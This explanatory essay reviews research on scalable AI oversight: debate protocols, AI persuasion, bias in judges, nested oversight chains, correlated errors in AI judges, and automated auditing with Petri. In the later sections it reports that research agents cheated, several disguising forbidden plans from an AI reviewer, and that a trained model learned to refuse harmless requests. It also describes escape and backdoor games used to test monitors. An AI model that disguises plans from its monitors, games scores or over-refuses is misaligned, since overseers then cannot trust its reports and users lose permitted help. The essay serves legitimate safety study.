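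### Arguments too long to refute

An honest debater may know that her opponent is wrong but be unable to show it. Beth Barnes described this "obfuscated arguments" problem in 2020. A dishonest debater breaks his case into many difficult claims, at least one of them false. The honest debater can't find the false claim, so the judge sees only a long argument that nobody has refuted.

If an argument has 200 steps and exactly one is false, an opponent who has to name the false step but can only guess has a 1 in 200 chance of being right. This is also a serious problem for decomposition, because a system can split an easy question into parts that are harder than the original.

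*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposes a different division of labor. A "prover" breaks the case into claims, and an "estimator" gives each claim a probability of being true. The prover then has to choose a claim and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues about that claim. The estimator therefore never has to locate the flaw. In the example, she can give every step a probability of 99.5%. If neither side can tell which step is false, the prover can't show that any of these estimates is unreasonable. But multiplied together they give

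$$0.995^{200} \approx 0.37$$

so the estimator has cast doubt on the conclusion by being slightly unsure of everything.

But she could treat a sound argument the same way. If all 200 steps are true, each estimate is too low by half a percentage point, an error that may be too small for an honest prover to demonstrate. The protocol therefore requires honest arguments to be stable, meaning roughly that small errors in the probabilities of the parts don't change the conclusion much. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) summarizes the result as showing that, under this condition, an honest debater can win without far more computing power than a dishonest one.

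If no stable argument exists, an honest estimator can still defeat a false claim, but the judge may also fail to accept a true one. Rejecting a true claim is safer than accepting a false one, but it could still rule out a lot of useful work, since a forecast of savings in thirty years, for example, may depend heavily on small differences in growth. The guarantee is a theorem about idealized debaters, and a human judge who can be swayed by flattery or bluster doesn't satisfy its assumptions.

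### Does persuasion favor the truth?

AI systems have become very good at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared them with humans in nearly 19,000 text conversations, mostly about British political issues. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the issues, spent an average of eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. They shifted people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more. Coaching narrowed the difference but didn't close it. In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much for charity as professional fundraisers did.

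Most of the AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much text they produced. They wrote almost 300 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false.

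This is worrying for an overseer who asks a single assistant whether its own work is sound. The effect on opinions mostly faded within five to ten months, but that would help little because her approval enters training straight away.

It is less obviously a problem for debate, because debate gives both sides the same persuasive ability. A simple model, using the same sigmoid function as the reward model in RLHF, makes this clearer:

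$$P(\text{honest side wins}) = \text{sigmoid}(t + s_{\text{honest}} - s_{\text{dishonest}})$$

The two s terms are the debaters' skill at persuasion, and t is the advantage that comes from being right. If the debaters are equally skilled, the s terms cancel, however large they are. So debate needs t to be positive, but it doesn't need persuasion in general to favor the truth. With equally skilled debaters, the honest side wins 57% of the time if t = 0.3 and 50% of the time if t = 0.

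Hackenburg and colleagues' results provide a lot of evidence about s but little about t, because nobody argued the other side in their conversations and most of the political questions had no correct answer. Still, if listeners rarely notice false claims unaided, they depend entirely on the honest debater to expose them.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured how much rhetorical tricks sway human judges when only one side of a debate uses them. They had language models debate who was guilty in four detective stories, then rewrote one side's arguments to be longer, full of jargon, subtly illogical or anchored to an early impression. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a culprit. On average the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

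In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people who judged debates did 7.6 points better than a coin toss. The subjects and debates differed, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a dishonest debater using a few tricks could cancel the whole advantage of an honest one who used none. An honest debater could restore the balance by using the same tricks, but that would mean training honest models to manipulate their judges.

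Liu and colleagues kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one AI judge, so a randomly chosen manipulation would probably have less effect. They also report that people were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain this difference, because there were only four stories, each with a fixed order, and the two in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier.

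People can resist some of this. Only 30% of participants correctly identified the manipulated side, but they chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest. Participants who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. They may have been better at the task, so someone would have to test whether telling judges to look for physical evidence helps.

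Even a small positive t could make debate useful for training. If honest arguments win 57% of the time, they earn more reward on average, and training can reinforce them over many debates. But even when t is positive on average, a false answer may nearly always win on some subjects, perhaps because it matches what people already believe. Training would then reinforce the false answer, and adding judges who share that belief wouldn't help. Researchers can measure t only where they know the answers. Jan Leike's team made little progress in 2025 on tasks without clear answers.

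For now, the most practical protection seems to be limiting how much an AI system can say. A word limit kept the DeepMind critic from overwhelming its judge, and when Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the length and speed of AI messages, AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters. But the DeepMind researchers point out that a critic limited to 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle mistake, and overseers need the most help with subtle mistakes.

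## Chains of AI overseers

If people can't judge a very capable system even with help, they could delegate the job to other AI systems. They would check a system whose work they can still judge, have it oversee a slightly more capable one, and repeat until the chain reaches the system they care about. Jan Leike's plan for an automated alignment researcher starts such a chain, and a bootstrapping experiment on chess puzzles used one to pass labels from small models to large ones. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) call this approach nested scalable oversight and try to calculate how often it would work.

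### The odds of a single link

They treat each link as a game between an overseer and a more capable opponent that is trying to get past it. Both players have Elo ratings, as in chess, and the overseer's chance of winning is

$$P(\text{overseer wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(S - O)/400}}$$

where O is the overseer's rating at this particular game and S is the opponent's. Equal ratings give 50%. An overseer who is 400 points behind wins one game in eleven, or about 9%.

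A player's rating at a game depends on its general ability, but only within limits. Engels and colleagues describe the relationship with a curve in three parts:

$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_{\text{low}} & g \le g_1 \\ E_{\text{low}} + \alpha\,(g - g_1) & g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_{\text{high}} & g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

Here g is general ability and E is the player's rating at the game. Below g₁, the player is too weak for a little more ability to change the rating. Between g₁ and g₂, each extra point of general ability adds α points to the rating. Above g₂, more ability adds nothing, as in tic-tac-toe, where two perfect players always draw. The overseer and its opponent have separate curves because catching a deception and carrying one out are different skills.

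### Why more links help only up to a point

A chain of overseers divides the whole gap in general ability into n equal steps. The system supervised in one step becomes the overseer in the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the chain works is the product of the chances for each step.

The formula is simple when both curves have a slope of 1. Let G be the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final system, and let A be the advantage that the task gives an overseer over an equally capable opponent, in Elo points. Then

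$$P(\text{chain works}) = \left(\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(G/n - A)/400}}\right)^{n}$$

With a general gap of 400 points, this gives:

| Steps | Each step, no advantage | Whole chain, no advantage | Each step, advantage of 400 | Whole chain, advantage of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 24% | 6% | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 36% | 2% | 85% | 52% |
| 10 | 44% | under 0.1% | 89% | 31% |

Smaller capability gaps between steps make each overseer more likely to succeed, but only up to a limit. Even with a tiny gap, an overseer faces an opponent about as capable as itself, so it would win 50% of the time with no advantage, or 91% of the time with a 400-point advantage. Once success rates are close to that limit, another step barely improves them and adds one more chance to fail.

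Larger capability gaps justify more links. When the task strongly favors the overseer, the best number of links for a gap of G is about G × ln(10)/400, which is between two and three for a gap of 400 and almost nine for a gap of 1,500. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is always best when the task gives the overseer no advantage. A chain therefore helps only if checking is easier than cheating at every link, which is a version of the claim that Leike and Wentworth disagreed about.

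### Four games

Engels and colleagues had language models play four games against each other, estimated the curves, and calculated how well the best chain would do across a 400-point gap in general capability.

| Game | The overseer's task | Chain success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose between two debaters, one of whom is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
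| Backdoor Code | Notice that someone has hidden a flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is by far the highest figure, but it is hardly better than guessing, because a judge who flips a coin would be right half the time. In the other games, an overseer who acts at random almost never wins.

The curves, which are more informative than the totals, show that more capable debaters were no better at winning over the judge, while more capable judges were usually better at judging. A designer would want this pattern, because progress in AI would then help the overseer more than its opponent. In Backdoor Code, the opponents gained more from ability than the overseers did, but mostly because more capable models wrote more backdoors that worked at all. Among working backdoors, those written by more capable models were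 no harder to detect.

These percentages are weak evidence about real oversight. Engels and colleagues ran the games in early 2025 with 14 models, whose general ratings (from people's votes on Chatbot Arena) spanned only 274 points, from 1103 to 1377. The results for a gap of 400 therefore depend on extending the curves in a straight line beyond the data. The models were deceptive because they were prompted to be. In Wargames, an AI narrator decided whether the escape had succeeded, and it often reused characters, such as a scientist called Dr. Anya Sharma who appeared in 12% of the games.

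Nobody ran a whole chain of overseers. The calculation treats a model as trustworthy once its overseer has won a game against it, but catching one backdoor doesn't make the model that wrote it a good overseer. That model would need training that removes its reasons to deceive, and none of the games involved training.

Engels and colleagues hope that the same method, applied to more realistic tasks, could one day estimate the risk of losing control of AI systems. If each new generation of systems needs its own successful chain, the chance of at least one failure grows with each generation, even if the failure rate is low. At a hypothetical failure rate of 10% per generation, the chance that every chain has worked falls below half by the seventh generation (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48).

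### Do the links fail independently?

Multiplying the success rates of the links assumes that the links fail independently. In the two-step chain above, each link holds 76% of the time, which gives 58% for both. The chain would work 76% of the time if the two links always failed together, and 52% of the time if they never did. So for a given success rate per link, shared failures make a chain more reliable than the formula predicts. Engels and colleagues note that dependence between steps could make errors either better or worse.

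Shared mistakes are dangerous mainly because they lower each link's success rate. An overseer with the same blind spot as the system it supervises will approve exactly the work it should reject. Shared mistakes also make backups less useful, as with two code reviewers who miss the same flaws. If each link had a second overseer that could also stop the system and made independent mistakes, the chain would work 89% of the time instead of 58%.

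Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap. Simple agreement is a poor measure, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions by chance. Their measure, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), subtracts this:

$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{c_{\text{observed}} - c_{\text{chance}}}{1 - c_{\text{chance}}}$$

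Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each sampled its answer from its own stated probabilities. Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies as the real ones would agree. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. Independent models would both be right 64% of the time and pick the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time, so they would agree on 65.3% of questions. If the real models agree on 80%, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.42. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than chance, and 1 means they agree completely.

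The researchers then asked nine models to judge, without an answer key, whether answers from 39 models were correct. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself. This held after the researchers adjusted for the judged models' actual accuracy, although the relationship was weaker for more capable judges. For example, one large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a large Llama model 67% correct, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

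Similarity also made training less useful. In 12 pairs of weak supervisors and strong students, the students gained more on tasks where the two models had initially made different mistakes. The students also learned some things that training on correct answers had not taught them. On questions where the supervisor was right and a student trained on correct answers was wrong, the student trained by the supervisor was right 42% of the time. So the usual ceiling in weak-to-strong experiments, which is the performance of a student trained on correct answers, may be too low if the supervisor knows something the student doesn't.

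Goel and colleagues grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in the same group. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. This finding matters most for chains because, if the trend continues, overseers will become more alike just as people start to depend on them more. However, the result is a correlation on multiple-choice questions, and the models are now old, so it doesn't establish how much the mistakes of today's systems overlap on open-ended work.

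### Judges that favor their relatives

Later studies have found similar favoritism. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that AI judges overestimate the accuracy of models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same provider. When the judge and the model make the same mistake, the judge marks the wrong answer as correct.

Favoritism is hard to measure because a judge may prefer its own family's answers simply because they are better. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) compared four families of open models, never letting a model judge its own answers. Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest, so when they measured how much each judge preferred its own family to the others, the Qwen judge seemed strongly biased (by 16 percentage points) and the Yi judge not at all. When they instead compared how different judges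 treated the same family's answers, the bias was 7.6 points for both. Across the four families it ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points, and adjusting for human judgments of quality didn't reduce it.

Familiarity may explain part of the family bias. Judges found text from their own family easier to predict, and adjusting for this removed about 61% of the effect. Answer order was a worse problem than family bias. When the researchers swapped the order of two answers, the judges picked a different winner 55% of the time.

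*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models rank eight answers to medical questions. On average, judges placed answers from their own model family 1.27 positions higher than other judges did, though this includes each judge's own answer. Using a different type of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of AI judge, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. More advanced versions did no better. Some of these errors may not be real, however, because the human raters who supplied the correct answers sometimes disagreed or followed unwritten conventions.

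These findings complicate a company's plan to build a chain of overseers, because its current model is the natural overseer for its next one. Other developers' models would probably share fewer mistakes with the next model, but the evidence from 130 models suggests that they would still share many. None of these studies measured whether overseers miss sabotage, which is much more serious than favoring one of two acceptable answers by a few points.

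### How automated auditing works

AI companies already rely heavily on AI overseers, though mostly in a single layer rather than a chain. According to Transformer, Anthropic has built auditing agents that design tests, try to provoke bad behavior and run open-ended investigations of new models. Leike's evidence that models have become better aligned also came from automated audits.

Petri is an open-source tool for running such audits. A person writes a short instruction that names the behavior to look for, such as deception. An AI auditor invents a scenario likely to bring out that behavior and talks to the model under test for one or more turns. An AI judge then reads the conversation and scores the worst behavior in it from 1 to 10. If the test is whether the model will help with a harmful request, a clear refusal scores 1, partial help scores 5 to 7, and concrete, usable help scores 8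 to 10.

A person decides what behavior to look for, an AI auditor creates situations that might expose it, and an AI judge scores the model's responses. This makes it practical to audit a model in hundreds of new conversations. But if the auditor can't create a situation that exposes the behavior, or the judge doesn't detect it, the model gets a good score.

### Automated researchers and their graders

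*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study Anthropic published in August 2026, used AI both to improve models and to measure the improvement. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and invented facts. Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one on a small open model for about half an hour, and shared their results.

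The agents' methods were scored by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result they closed, using a geometric mean across three to five benchmarks. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks but only 10% on a third scores 40%, so the agents needed to improve on all of them to score well. The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking). They also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven problems for which the researchers had submitted ideas. But the researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

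Whether these numbers mean anything depends on who did the grading:

| What needed checking | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|
| Whether the benchmarks were sound | People, who read about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each |
| Whether the model's behavior improved | Fixed rules on some benchmarks, AI judges on others |
| Whether a method broke the rules | Claude Opus 4.8, which read the code before training |
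| Whether the improvement carried over to new conversations | Petri, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both auditor and judge |
| Whether the agents had cheated | An AI monitor, with Claude Opus 4.8 reviewing what it flagged |

AI systems took most of the measurements, using instruments that people chose and inspected. The agents and two of their checkers ran on the same model, a risk described in the research on shared mistakes. The main audits were less exposed to this risk because a Claude model judged models from other families.

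Chen and colleagues also hid one benchmark for each problem from the agents, using file permissions that the agents' processes couldn't bypass. On all ten hidden benchmarks, the top method did better than the untrained model. The Petri audits gave the same result in almost every case. This is good evidence that the improvements were real, because the agents had not optimized against either check.

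It is weaker evidence that a higher score meant a safer model. To test for deception, Chen and colleagues audited four methods from different points on the leaderboard. The untrained model scored 7.5 on Petri's scale, where lower is better. A method near the bottom of the leaderboard scored 8.1, one in the middle 5.4, and the winner 5.7. Moving from the middle to the top brought no measurable improvement. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in material it reads, the winner was only slightly better than the middle method. The methods may have already gained all they could from the benchmarks, the small models may have reached their limit, or further gains may come slowly. Four methods on each of two problems are too few to tell which explanation is right.

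A larger experiment shows what can happen when a model is trained to score well on an audit. Twelve agents spent a week training a 32-billion-parameter model to do better on a Petri audit of ten dangers at once. The version with the highest score closed 48% of the gap, but it had learned to refuse harmless requests. Chen and colleagues had a separate check for this, which rejected that version. The best version that passed closed only 22%. The audit alone would have favored the less helpful model, and the separate check existed only because people had foreseen this particular shortcut.

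The monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a better score by chance. In eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI reviewer. None of the 39 became a winning method. But the 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues point out that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

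### A weaker model trains a stronger one

The same study tested something close to a real link in a chain of AI overseers. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score. The released version of Opus 4.8, with its full training, closed 72%. Sonnet 5 used only about 2,400 examples.

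This is encouraging, but the step was very small. The two models score 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Sonnet 5 also chose its best attempt using the same kind of audit that produced the final score, so the audit was no longer the independent check it had been for the small models. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning.

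Researchers already knew how to measure the ten problems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends using correct answers to measure how often each judge is wrong about each model, which is possible for known problems. But a failure that first appears in a more capable system has no benchmark yet, so the agents have nothing to improve. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict such failures from those in earlier generations. They could test its predictions on past models whose failures are already known.
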